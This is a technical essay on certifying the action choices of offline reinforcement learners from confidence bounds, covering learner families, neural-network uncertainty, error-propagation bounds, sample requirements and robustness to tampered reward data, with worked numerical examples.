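Suppose the data show that one action's value lies in [0.6, 0.7] and another's lies in [0.4, 0.9]. A pessimist compares the lower bounds and takes the first action, while an optimist compares the upper bounds and takes the second. A learner that uses the midpoint as its point estimate is indifferent, because both midpoints are 0.65. No single prediction holds for all three learners. Neither action passes the test, because each one's lower bound is 0.3 below the other's upper bound, which gives it a margin of −0.3.

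The actions differ only in how much evidence supports them. If the intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality with the same error allowance, the first action has 25 times as many visits as the second.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, place these learners in one family for problems with a single period. Each learner chooses the action with the highest

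average reward + α/√n

where n is the number of visits to the action. A negative α makes the learner pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and zero makes it trust the average. If all actions have the same n, every member of the family makes the same choice.

When α is the same for all actions, the difference between two actions' scores is linear in α, so if the most pessimistic and most optimistic learners choose the same action, every learner between them does too. The separate-bounds test is stricter because it also allows a different α for each action. It covers even a learner that is as pessimistic as possible about the target action and as optimistic as possible about all the others.

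Xiao and colleagues prove that, within suitable limits on α, all members of the family are optimal in the worst case up to a logarithmic factor, so an analyst cannot use worst-case performance to rule out one type of learner. Pessimistic learners do well if the data contain many tries of a good action, while optimistic ones do well if the data cover the bad actions thoroughly and neglect the good ones. Simulations with 100 actions confirmed that each approach wins in some cases.

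When there are many actions, an analyst has some reason to expect a pessimistic learner. If the data cover a randomly chosen subset of 100 actions, the pessimist has the better performance guarantee at least 99 per cent of the time. With two actions, neither type of learner has an advantage. These results could help an analyst guess which learner someone will use, but they do not justify a certificate based on lower bounds alone.

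### Actions missing from the data

The disagreement is greatest for an untried action, such as y in L in the earlier variant of the example. The optimist chooses y because it might be worth 1, while the pessimist chooses x because y might be worth nothing. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) avoids an infinite penalty by treating an unvisited pair as if it had one visit, but the penalty is still very large.

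If a learner relies on point estimates, its choice depends on the arbitrary default reward it assigns to unvisited combinations of actions. Wu and colleagues assume a default of 0, so the learner would choose x here, but it would choose y with a default of 0.5. A posterior-sampling learner with a uniform prior over y's average reward would choose y in about 70 per cent of draws, since x is worth about 0.3.

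An untried action can also affect earlier choices. At the start, the optimist values A at 1.51 and B at 1.44, and the pessimist values them at 1.15 and 0.75, so both choose A. But some plausible models with a reward of 1 for y in L and slightly unfavourable numbers elsewhere make B worth 1.41 and A worth 1.34, so a learner that planned in one of them would choose B. In a problem with several periods, agreement between the optimist and the pessimist therefore does not guarantee that every learner planning in a plausible model would choose the same action.

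Knowledge of the system might settle whether x passes, without new trials of y. If the system's design guaranteed that y could not yield more than 0.2 in L, x would pass with a margin of 0.05.

### Learners with larger bonuses

The certificate does not cover a learner whose bonuses push its internal values outside the analyst's bounds. This happens easily, because algorithm designers often choose large bonuses to make their proofs work or to encourage exploration.

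Zhang and Ying, in *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification*, study a learner that explores optimistically and then commits to the action with the highest lower bound. Its bonus is √(2l/n), where l is slightly larger than the logarithm of the total number of rounds T. They enlarge the bonus so that the learner explores inferior actions a little more before committing.

Suppose the target has an average reward of 0.50 from 1,154 visits and the alternative has 0.25 from 100 visits. At the error allowance used so far, the Hoeffding radii are 0.05 and 0.17, so the target passes with a margin of 0.03. With 100,000 rounds and l = ln T + √(ln T), the learner's bonuses are 0.16 and 0.55. While exploring, the learner adds these bonuses to the averages, which gives 0.66 for the target and 0.80 for the alternative, so it chooses the alternative. If it had to commit with the same data, it would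 subtract the bonuses, which gives 0.34 and −0.30, and choose the target.

Large bonuses do not always change the choice. The penalty in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* is proportional to H ln(HSA/δ)/√n, for S states, A actions and H periods. Even with a constant of 1, this is 0.32 per period in the two-period example, compared with the 0.10 that Hoeffding's inequality requires in the first period. The learner would still choose action A at the start, because actions A and B have the same number of visits and therefore the same penalty. The analyst could predict this by running that algorithm, but not from the original bounds.

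### Learners that randomise or imitate the data

A learner that sometimes acts at random will not always choose the target, but the margin can still give a minimum probability of choosing it. Suppose the learner picks uniformly among k actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest internal value. If the margin is positive, whatever its size, the learner chooses the target with probability 1 − ε + ε/k. For two actions and ε = 0.1, this is 0.95.

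The size does matter for a softmax learner, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(internal value/τ). The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Dividing through by the target's term gives

P(target) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dₐ/τ))

where the sum runs over the alternatives and dₐ is the target's internal value minus that of alternative a. If the internal values respect the bounds, each difference is at least the margin m. With k actions, therefore,

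P(target) ≥ 1 / (1 + (k − 1) exp(−m/τ))

At the start of the example, the margin m is 0.14 and the number of actions k is 2. With a temperature of 0.05, exp(−2.8) is about 0.061, so the learner chooses A with probability at least 0.94. If its internal values equal the estimates, the difference is 0.40 and the probability exceeds 0.999. With ten actions and the same margin, the guarantee would fall to 0.65. Guaranteeing 0.99 with two actions would require a temperature of about 0.03 or lower.

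This calculation assumes that the learner randomises when it acts but computes its values as if it would choose the best action later. If its values account for its own later randomness, G and L are worth slightly less to it. With two actions, softmax loses at most 0.28τ, or 0.014 here, relative to always choosing the better one. The guaranteed difference between A and B then falls to 0.126, and the minimum probability falls to about 0.93.

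Many offline learners are also penalised for departing from the behaviour in the data. Suppose a learner maximises its expected internal value minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from the recorded behaviour, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is a softmax that multiplies each action's weight by its frequency in the data. If the records contain A in 5 per cent of cases and B in 95 per cent, a margin of 0.14 and τ = 0.05 guarantee A a probability of only 0.46. The learner might therefore choose B more often than A even though every plausible model favours A.

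### Whether neural networks give valid bounds

Most large problems have too many states for a table, so the learner uses a neural network to predict action values. The confidence radii bound the error in the data's averages, but not how far the network's predictions are from the values those averages imply.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) recounts a 1996 proof that fitted Q-evaluation, the prototype of many deep learning methods, can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting, and a one-parameter linear function that can represent the true values exactly. This can happen because the method repeatedly fits the function to targets computed from its previous fit, and the function may be unable to represent those targets. With infinite data on every pair, the plausible set would contain only the true model, yet the learner's values could still be arbitrarily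 wrong.

Researchers often estimate a network's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Some methods treat the lowest prediction as a lower bound. *RE-SAC* (2026) shows that the lower of two predictions equals their average minus half their difference, so using it does not correct an error that both networks share. If the true value is 1.0 and the networks predict 1.3 and 1.4, the supposed lower bound is 1.3. *CARE-VI* (2026) raises the same objection to measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between networks.

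Shared errors are likely because the networks usually learn from the same experience. *BCPPO* (2026) bounds the error from using only a few networks, but the proof assumes that their outputs are independent. *BCPPO* acknowledges that its own networks share experience and training targets, and that the proof does not show that their spread is a valid measure of model uncertainty. *Quantile of Means* avoids this problem by giving each estimate separate data, but its guarantee applies to tables, not neural networks.

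An ensemble's spread may also measure a different kind of uncertainty than a confidence radius does. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the uncertainty due to limited data from the randomness of training. In its experiments, training randomness was the larger of the two, and the ensembles mostly captured that. An analyst predicting a network's choice needs to account for both, since two training runs on identical data may favour different actions.

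Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions from a broad set of proposals and raises the values of actions in the data (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This makes the learner less likely to choose an action whose value it has only extrapolated.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than a lower bound for every action. For a variant of CQL, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the predicted state value is below the true one if the penalty is large enough. A state value is an average over the actions the policy might take. Suppose a policy chooses A and B equally often, and their true values are 1.28 and 0.88. Predictions of 0.90 for A and 1.10 for B average 1.00, which is below the true average of 1.08, but they rank B above A. CQL also provides no upper bounds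 for the alternatives. According to *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026), CQL tends to underestimate values severely, so the target's internal value could easily fall below the analyst's lower bound.

The direct way to judge such bounds is to measure interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The evidence on coverage is thin and mixed. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deep ensembles have had good interval coverage in some examples but have rarely matched Gaussian processes. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls existing implementations brittle across environments and measures the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error. A high correlation helps exploration but does not establish coverage, because making every interval ten times narrower would leave the correlation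 unchanged.

Conformal prediction offers a more principled way to set the width. It measures a model's errors on held-out data and chooses a width that would have covered, say, 90 per cent of them. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) applies this to policy evaluation. It reports that, in repeated simulations with a 90 per cent target, its intervals were shorter and had better coverage than those of the methods it was compared with. But these are prediction intervals, which are meant to contain an individual outcome, whereas a certificate needs bounds on expected values that hold for all the relevant actions at once.

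The guarantee also requires the held-out data to resemble the cases where the learner will use the intervals. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) points out that a learner breaks this assumption when its changing policy determines what data it sees. An adaptive version adjusts the interval width after each error and achieves the target rate in the long run. That rate is an average over many predictions, so the intervals can still be wrong repeatedly about one action.

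*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal prediction to scale the disagreement in an ensemble. The method measures the difference between each state's predicted value and the observed reward plus the discounted value predicted for the next state. Small differences do not ensure accurate values. Even if the average difference were at most 0.1 in every state, the values could still be wrong by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.99. Upadhyay states that the scaling is not a guarantee for individual states.

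The method still improved performance, averaging 85.2 on nine simulated robot tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. But the best weight for the disagreement penalty varied by task. In a single-run comparison, the method scored 77.4 on one walking task with a weight of 1, but on a hopping task it scored 13.7 with that weight and 58.1 with a weight of 0. The final version uses a weight of 0 on that hopping task, so it subtracts nothing for disagreement there. Good scores are therefore poor evidence that a learner's lower bounds are valid.

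For a neural network, the analyst can instead train the actual learner several times on the same data with different random seeds. If all 20 independent runs choose the target in the state of interest, the chance that another run would choose differently is below 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to that algorithm, those settings and that dataset.

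## Turning the margin into a tolerance for estimation error

At a radius of 0.05, A stays ahead of B by 0.14 even in the worst case, so the estimates could be somewhat less accurate and A would still pass. How much less accurate depends on how far errors in the rewards and transition probabilities can move the action values, and how far those values can move before the ranking changes.

### The 2e rule

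Suppose that every estimated action value in a state, written Q̂, is within e of the true value. If the target's estimate exceeds every other estimate by more than 2e, the target is the best action, because

Q(target) ≥ Q̂(target) − e > Q̂(alternative) + e ≥ Q(alternative)

This is the separate-bounds test with the same error for every action.

The rule uses the estimated gap, which the analyst knows only after collecting data. If the true gap is Δ, the estimated gap could be as small as Δ − 2e, so it is certain to exceed 2e only if Δ is more than 4e. An error below Δ/2 would be enough if the estimated gap equaled Δ, but guaranteeing in advance that a study will succeed requires an error below Δ/4, which takes about four times as much data.

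When the gap is smaller than 2e, the learner may choose the wrong action, but that choice loses at most 2e in value. In a discounted problem, the learner might make this mistake in every period, and the losses add up to at most 2e + γ·2e + γ²·2e + … = 2e/(1 − γ). The stopping rule for elimination is based on this bound, which holds for any table of values within e of the optimal ones, including one learned without a model.

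A smaller bound applies if the values come from planning in one estimated model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that if the model gives every policy's value to within e, the policy that is best in the model loses at most 2e in total, because the model can overrate that policy by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the earlier bound is 2 and this one is 0.2. If the gap exceeds 2e in every state, the loss is zero in both cases.

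### From model errors to value errors

An analyst usually knows the errors in the rewards and transitions rather than e itself. Let r be the largest error in any reward and p the largest L1 error in any next-state distribution. In period h of H, the error in an action value has three parts:

- the reward error, at most r
- the error from misplaced probability, at most p(H − h)/2, because at most p/2 of the probability is in the wrong place and, with rewards between 0 and 1, next-state values differ by at most H − h
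- the error already present in the next-state values

Adding these up from the last period back to period h gives

error at period h ≤ (H − h + 1)r + p(H − h)(H − h + 1)/4

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which comes from Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's work on exploration. The reward part grows linearly with the number of remaining periods, and the transition part grows with the square of that number.

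In the two-period example with a common radius u, r is u. An error of u in the probability of G means an equal and opposite error for L, so p is 2u. The formula gives 3u for the first period. The 2e rule then requires 0.40 > 6u, so u must be below 0.067. The exact bounds are only 2.6u from the estimates because G and L differ in value by 0.6, while the formula allows for a difference of 1. Replacing H − h in the second part with the actual spread of the estimated next-state values gives 2.6u here.

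This refinement matters more over longer horizons. With two possible next states per pair, the general formula gives an error of uH(H + 1)/2 at the start, or 55u for ten periods. With the same gap and error allowance per interval, u would have to be below 0.0036, which requires about 218,000 visits per pair. If the next-state values are close together, far fewer visits are actually needed.

For a discounted problem with no fixed end, the same argument gives

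error ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γp/(2(1 − γ)²)

Lobel and Parr point out that this can exceed the largest possible value. With r = 0.05, p = 0.10 and γ = 0.99, it gives an error of 500, although no policy can be worth more than 100. The formula counts p/2 of the probability as newly misplaced in every period, so after enough periods it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead track the overlap between the state distributions in the two models. At least a share 1 − p/2 of the overlap remains after each period, which leads to

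error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − p/2))

For the same numbers this is 84. With γ = 0.9, the two formulas give 5.0 and 3.4, out of a possible 10.

No smaller bound holds for all models with these errors. Lobel and Parr prove this with two models. In the first, the process stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the second, that state has reward 1 − r, and with probability p/2 per period the process moves permanently to a state with reward 0. The difference between the state's values in the two models equals the bound.

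Even the improved formula is too pessimistic for most certificates. An error of 3.4 would require a gap of 6.9 on a scale that ends at 10. The formulas show how errors grow and help with rough planning, but the two recursions give tighter bounds for an actual dataset because they use its estimated values.

### Reading a margin as a tolerance

In the example, we can solve the two recursions for any common radius u. The lower value of A is 1.28 − 2.6u and the upper value of B is 0.88 + 2.6u, so the margin at the start is 0.40 − 5.2u. In L, x is worth at least 0.30 − u and y at most 0.10 + u, so the margin there is 0.20 − 2u. The number multiplying u is the margin's sensitivity to the radius.

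| State | Estimated gap | Sensitivity | Margin at u = 0.05 | Radius at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| L | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Start | 0.40 | 5.2 | 0.14 | 0.077 |

L has the smallest margin at a radius of 0.05, but as the radius grows, the start fails first, at 0.077, while L still passes. The start is more sensitive because it depends on more estimates. The immediate rewards of A and B contribute 2 to its sensitivity, the second-period rewards another 2, and the two transition probabilities 1.2. An analyst should therefore divide each margin by its sensitivity before comparing states. At a radius of 0.05, the remaining tolerance is 0.14/5.2 = 0.027 at the start and 0.10/2 = 0.05 in L.

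Larger problems rarely have such a simple formula, and their radii differ between pairs. The analyst can instead multiply all radii by a common factor, rerun the recursions and search for the factor at which the first margin reaches zero. Bisection works for this search because larger radii only add models to the plausible set, so no margin can rise. In the example the factor is 1.54, so the radii could grow by 54 per cent, which corresponds to having only 42 per cent of the data.

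We can also use that figure to judge doubts about the data. If every result appeared twice in the records, the correct radius would be 0.071 and the policy would still pass. If every result appeared four times, as in the earlier example of repeated patients, the radius would be 0.10 and the start would fail. The policy would also pass if, on top of sampling error, every estimate had an unknown bias of up to 0.026. It would fail if we allowed for the hidden confounding described earlier, which shifted both transition probabilities by 0.28.

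### How many visits a certificate takes

With Hoeffding's interval and a total error allowance of 5 per cent, a radius just below 0.077 requires 488 visits to each state-action pair. The separate-bounds test then passes everywhere. If every run begins at the start state, collecting these visits takes at least 1,952 runs.

The shared-model test needs less data. Its smallest difference between A and B is

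(0.1 − 2u) + (0.5 − 2u)(0.6 − 2u) = 0.40 − 4.2u + 4u²

which remains positive up to a radius of 0.106, or down to 258 visits per pair. In L the two tests are identical and still require a radius below 0.10. L is therefore the limiting state for the shared-model test, and 289 visits per pair are enough. The 199 extra visits per pair for the separate-bounds test pay for its wider reach, since it also covers learners whose values do not come from a single plausible model.

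Both counts assume the estimates stay as they are in the table. If those estimates were the true values and someone collected a new dataset with 488 visits per pair, the estimated gap at the start would fall below 0.40 about half the time, and the test would usually fail in those cases. To guarantee at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, the planner has to allow for estimates that are off by u as well as for the radius u around them. This halves the permitted radius to 0.038 and raises the requirement to 1,950 visits per pair.

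Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra visits. Cutting the total error allowance from 5 to 1 per cent raises the required number of visits from 488 to 624, because that number depends on the allowance only through its logarithm.

### Why near-ties are expensive

If a state has estimated gap Δ and sensitivity c, the radius must be below Δ/c. Hoeffding's formula then gives

visits per pair > c² ln(2/α) / (2Δ²)

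Halving the gap between the estimated rewards of x and y quadruples the number of visits needed to certify x over y in L. The table shows how many visits would be needed if the gap were smaller.

| Estimated gap in L | Visits to each action |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 289 |
| 0.10 | 1,154 |
| 0.05 | 4,615 |
| 0.01 | 115,367 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A better interval can reduce these numbers, but no valid method avoids the inverse square in general. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, give a lower limit for any learner that must name the optimal policy with error probability at most δ. On average it needs at least

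ln(1/(2.4δ)) / Γ

episodes. Here Γ measures how much information an episode gives, under the best exploration policy, for distinguishing the true model from the alternative model that is hardest to rule out. An alternative is any model in which the truly optimal policy is no longer optimal.

For a single state with two actions whose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives Γ = Δ²/8. In the hardest alternatives, both averages move by Δ/2 to the midpoint between them, with one ending slightly above the other. The information per observation is proportional to the square of the distance each average moves. At a 5 per cent error probability, any valid method therefore needs about 424 tries on average for a gap of 0.2 and about 1,696 for a gap of 0.1.

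An exact tie has no unique best action, and Kone and Jamieson exclude ties by assumption. In practice a near-tie often matters little. If x were better than y by 0.01 in L, choosing y there would lose an average of 0.002 per run, since A leads to L one time in five. That difference is too small to justify 115,367 trials of each action. It makes more sense to set an acceptable loss and stop once the possible loss is below that.

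Two policies can be nearly tied in value even when the actions they differ on are not. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) keeps a confidence sequence for the value of each policy. It shows that once these intervals are narrower than the smallest gap between the best policy and any other, the best policy's lower bound exceeds every other policy's upper bound. In the example, the target policy is worth 1.28, and the policy that differs only by choosing y in L is worth 1.24. The gap between the policies is therefore 0.04, although the gap between the actions is 0.20. With bounds from the plausible set, separating these two policies would take about 52,600 visits per pair, compared with 488 for the state-by-state test.

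### Sample needs that depend on the gaps

Actions that are much worse than the best need less data to rule out than its closest competitor does. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, in a bandit, their elimination rule needs a number of tries proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior actions, apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is how much worse each action is than the best. Suppose there are ten actions, and one is 0.1 worse than the best and eight are 0.5 worse. Trying all ten until the closest pair is settled takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 units. Elimination takes about 2 × 100 + 8 × 4 = 232, because the eight poor actions are eliminated early.

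Extending this to several periods is harder because whether an action is good depends on later states that the learner may not yet know well. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) does so for regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with always following an optimal policy. Worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, but the paper proves that optimistic learners can keep regret to a multiple of log T when the gaps are positive. For each inferior action, the multiple contains a term H³/gap. This term scales with 1/gap rather than 1/gap² because the learner tries the action roughly 1/gap² times and loses about one gap each time.

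Their proof relies on a step they call clipping. An optimistic learner takes an inferior action only if it overestimates that action's value by at least the gap. Either the action's own bonus is still at least on the order of gap/H because the learner has not tried the action enough, or most of the overestimate comes from later states. In the latter case, the proof counts the error at those states. The analysis can then ignore every bonus that is small relative to the gap, which limits the total.

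The bound also contains a term in which the smallest gap anywhere in the problem counts once for every optimal state-action pair. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that existing optimistic algorithms cannot avoid this term. They construct a two-period problem with S states in which one state has a tiny gap and all others have gaps of at least one half. The sum of the inverse gaps is about S + 1/gap, but these algorithms lose at least on the order of S/gap, so one tiny gap can make them over-explore in every state. For 100 states and a gap of 0.001, that is 100,000 instead of 1,100, up to constants.

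Later work has mainly reduced the dependence on the horizon. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, compare earlier bounds on a common scale, where the factor multiplying the inverse gaps is H³ for Simchowitz and Jamieson and H⁵ or H⁶ for several algorithms published since. They lower it to H², or less if total rewards vary little, and prove that the term for inferior actions cannot be improved except by logarithmic factors. Their lower bound also shows that rarely visited states, which worst-case analyses often neglect, can contribute substantially to the regret. According to *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025), a version of Q-learning that explores by random sampling also achieves logarithmic regret, without knowing the smallest gap in advance. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based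 Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that some problems with rewards and transitions linear in d features force any learner to incur regret on the order of dH³ log K/gap over K episodes, where gap is the smallest gap.

Low regret is a poor guide to how many samples a certificate needs. A learner with low regret avoids actions that look bad, but a certificate requires trying them often enough to prove that they are bad. Kone and Jamieson cite a 2022 proof that algorithms with good regret cannot achieve the best possible sample count for identification in every problem.

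For identification itself, the worst-case requirement is on the order of SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal, and *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) reports that the best guarantees still exceed this by logarithmic factors. Gap-dependent methods can do much better on easy problems. The leading term for one of them, MOCA, adds up over the periods the largest value of

1 / (max(ε, gap)² × probability of visiting the pair)

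and multiplies the sum by H². The visiting probability is the one under the exploration policy that makes this largest value as small as possible. An action that the learner can reach in only one run out of a hundred therefore costs a hundred times as many runs as one it can try every time. Replacing small gaps by ε keeps near-ties from dominating the total.

### Settling for a policy above a threshold

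A user may only need to know that a policy is better than current practice. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) distinguishes three problems, each with its own sample requirements: finding an optimal policy, finding one that improves on current practice, and deciding whether an improvement exists.

Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, ask for any policy whose expected total reward reaches a threshold μ₀. If the best policy is worth V* and V* exceeds μ₀, the expected number of episodes for their algorithm has two parts. The part that depends on the required confidence is at most proportional to

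H² ln(1/δ) / (V* − μ₀)²

and contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions. The other part does grow with both, but it does not increase when the user demands more confidence.

The algorithm achieves this saving by separating exploration from testing. It first explores at low confidence until it finds a promising policy, then runs that policy repeatedly and averages the total rewards. Testing a single policy does not require accurate estimates for every state and action, so the strict confidence requirement applies only to that average. If the test fails, the algorithm resumes exploring.

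The target policy in the example has an estimated value of 1.28, and each run yields a total between 0 and 2. If the threshold is 1.0 and the analyst fixed the policy in advance, 77 runs with an average of 1.28 are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy's value is above the threshold. Proving the policy optimal with 488 visits per pair took at least 1,952 runs. However, showing that a policy exceeds the threshold, like certifying a bound on the loss, does not predict what another learner would choose.

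Proving that no policy reaches the threshold takes many more episodes, because any untested action could be part of a good policy. Li and Cheung show that in some problems every valid algorithm needs on the order of HSA ln(1/δ)/(μ₀ − V*)² episodes to prove it. Near-ties are still a problem here. Li and Cheung cite a 2019 proof that the expected number of episodes is infinite if V* equals the threshold.

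Li and Cheung tested the algorithm on two small problems with four states arranged in a row, eight periods and an error allowance of 0.1 per cent. It needed fewer episodes at all five thresholds than a standard method for finding near-optimal policies, even though they gave that method the distance between the best value and the threshold. Every instance had a policy above the threshold, so they did not test the harder case, in which no policy is above it.

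### Sending new samples where they help most

When the test fails, collecting more data on every pair is wasteful. Suppose the analyst has 289 visits to each pair, L just passes, and the margin at the start is −0.12. With separate radii for each pair, A and B each contribute 1.6 to the sensitivity of 5.2 at the start, x contributes 1.1 in G and 0.9 in L, and y contributes nothing in either state. Another 100 visits to each of A and B would therefore raise the margin to −0.08, while using those 200 visits on y in G and L would not change it.

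An additional visit to a pair with n visits and radius u reduces the radius by about u/(2n). The margin grows by that amount times the pair's sensitivity, so the next sample should go to the pair with the largest gain per unit of sampling effort. In a large problem, the analyst can find each pair's sensitivity by shrinking its radius slightly and rerunning the recursions.

With a simulator that can start from any pair, an allocation close to the best possible one looks like this:

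| Pair | Equal visits | Targeted visits |
|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 488 | 530 |
| B at the start | 488 | 530 |
| x in G | 488 | 411 |
| y in G | 488 | 17 |
| x in L | 488 | 454 |
| y in L | 488 | 200 |
| Total | 2,928 | 2,142 |

Targeting reduces the number of trials by 27 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from y in G, which is so much worse than x that 17 trials are enough to rule it out. Ruling out y in L takes 200 trials because the gap between it and x is smaller.

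If every run has to begin at the start, the saving is larger. About 1,160 runs are enough instead of 1,952, provided the states occur at their estimated rates. Although A is the better action, the learner would take it in 40 per cent of the runs and B in the rest, because B leads more often to L, where the second-period comparison is close. It would choose x in almost all visits to G and alternate between x and y in L.

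Kone and Jamieson's algorithm automates this kind of search. After each episode it finds the policy that is best under the current estimates. It then draws random models compatible with the data, from a deliberately widened distribution, until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal. This "challenger" tends to differ from the estimates at pairs with few visits, and the algorithm uses it to decide where to explore next. Kone and Jamieson prove that the number of episodes approaches their lower limit as the permitted error probability goes to zero. Each episode takes about as much computation as ordinary planning, whereas some earlier methods had to list every policy.

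Any sampling rule that depends on past outcomes requires confidence sequences instead of the fixed-sample-size intervals used to derive the counts above. It is simpler to choose the allocation from a pilot dataset, fix the number of visits to each pair, and compute the certificate from new data alone.

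## Checking the certificate against tampered data

The confidence radii cover only sampling error, so they do not protect against someone who alters the records. If someone adds 0.2 to every recorded reward for B, the average and Hoeffding's interval both shift up by 0.2, and the interval gets no wider. The altered data can therefore certify a bad action at the same 95 per cent confidence.

Intervals that use the variance do no better. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) prove that the smallest reward changes that impose a policy always include one that shifts all rewards of a state-action pair by the same amount, which leaves the variance unchanged. Cruder tampering can even narrow the interval. If someone replaced all 1,154 rewards of a pair with a single number, the variance would be zero and the empirical Bernstein radius would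 fall to about 0.012.

### What it costs to overturn the choice of A

Suppose an attacker can change only the first-period rewards in the two-period example and wants the learner to start with B. Each action has 1,154 visits, so taking one unit of reward from A's records, or adding one to B's, changes the estimated gap between the two action values by 1/1,154. The gap is 0.40, and the radii around the two values add up to 0.26.

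| Result of the tampering | Required shift | Total change in recorded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A loses its certificate | 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14 | 162 |
| The point estimates tie | 0.40 | 462 |
| B reaches the threshold of its own certificate | 0.40 + 0.26 = 0.66 | 762 |

Between 162 and 462 units, a learner that trusts the point estimates still chooses A, but the analyst can no longer predict what other learners will do. Above 762, every learner whose internal values respect the bounds chooses B, and an analyst who runs the test will certify the wrong action. An attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm therefore needs 300 more units to guarantee B than one who knows the learner trusts the point estimates.

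If every reward is 0 or 1, each altered record changes the total by one unit, so a change of 162 units requires altering 7 per cent of the 2,308 first-period records, and a change of 762 requires altering a third of them. The attacker cannot reach 762 by raising B's rewards alone, because B's average is 0.4 and cannot exceed 1. At least 0.06 of the shift has to come from lowering A's rewards.

More untampered data makes the certificate harder to remove by tampering, because each record counts for less and the margin is larger. With 4,616 visits to each action, the radius is 0.025 and the margin is 0.27, so removing A's certificate would take about 1,246 units, almost eight times as many.

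An attacker with wider access needs to change less. Someone who could alter any reward would target L, where x leads y by only 0.10 and about 116 units of change are enough to make the policy fail. Someone who could alter whole records could also change where A led. Changing a record's reward from 1 to 0 and its next state from G to L lowers A's value by 1.6/1,154, so altering 101 such records would remove the certificate at the start.

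### Repeating the test with wider radii

An auditor who can put a limit on the tampering can allow for it. If the recorded rewards of a pair with n visits differ from the honest ones by at most C in total, their average is wrong by at most C/n. The radius becomes

√( ln(2/α) / (2n) ) + C/n

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) use a radius of this form in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, for a bandit learner that knows C and successively eliminates actions. Their motivating examples include advertising clicks and restaurant reviews, most of them genuine and some fake.

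If at most 50 units of first-period reward are false, the radius for the immediate rewards of A and B grows from 0.05 to 0.093. The lower value of A is then 1.11 and the upper value of B is 1.05, so A still passes. With 100 units, the lower value of A is 0.03 below the upper value of B, so A fails.

The widened test is stricter than it needs to be. It fails at 81 units, although an attacker needs 162, because it applies the full budget to both A and B, even though a unit used on A's records can't also be used on B's. The auditor can instead check whether the policy would pass on every dataset that differs from the recorded one by at most C in total. At the start, this means subtracting C/n from the margin once, which restores the limit of 162. The difference is larger if the false rewards could be anywhere in the data. Widening every reward radius then allows for only 40 units before the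 start fails, whereas a shared budget allows for 115 before L fails.

The limit C has to come from outside the dataset, for example from a log of who could edit the records. A learner that is still collecting data does not need to know C. Lykouris and colleagues run several elimination procedures in parallel, some of which sample so rarely that they receive only a small part of the false data. The results of these slow procedures can override those of the fast ones.

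That option disappears once the dataset is fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the data do not cover all actions well, no method can in general adapt to an unknown share of altered records. They also show that some loss is unavoidable even when the share is known. With k state-action pairs, at least one pair has no more than 1/k of the records. An attacker who alters a share ε of the dataset, all within that pair's records, can shift the pair's average reward by kε. If a rival action's true reward lies halfway between the original average and the altered one, the learner cannot tell which action is better. Whichever it chooses, it loses kε/2 if the other is better.

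Collecting more data does not remove this loss if the attacker can alter the same share of it. In the example, 1 per cent of all 6,924 records is 69, enough to move one average by 0.06. Altering 3.3 per cent of the records can make x and y tie in L, however large the dataset is. An auditor who cannot rule out that much tampering should not certify x there.

The same correction works over several periods. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), the bonus for a pair with n visits includes a term proportional to CH²/n, where C is now an upper bound on the number of corrupted episodes and H is the number of periods. The factor is H² because one corrupted episode may visit a pair up to H times and distort a value of up to H each time. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) derives lower and upper value estimates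 for several agents when a known fraction of the preference data is corrupt.

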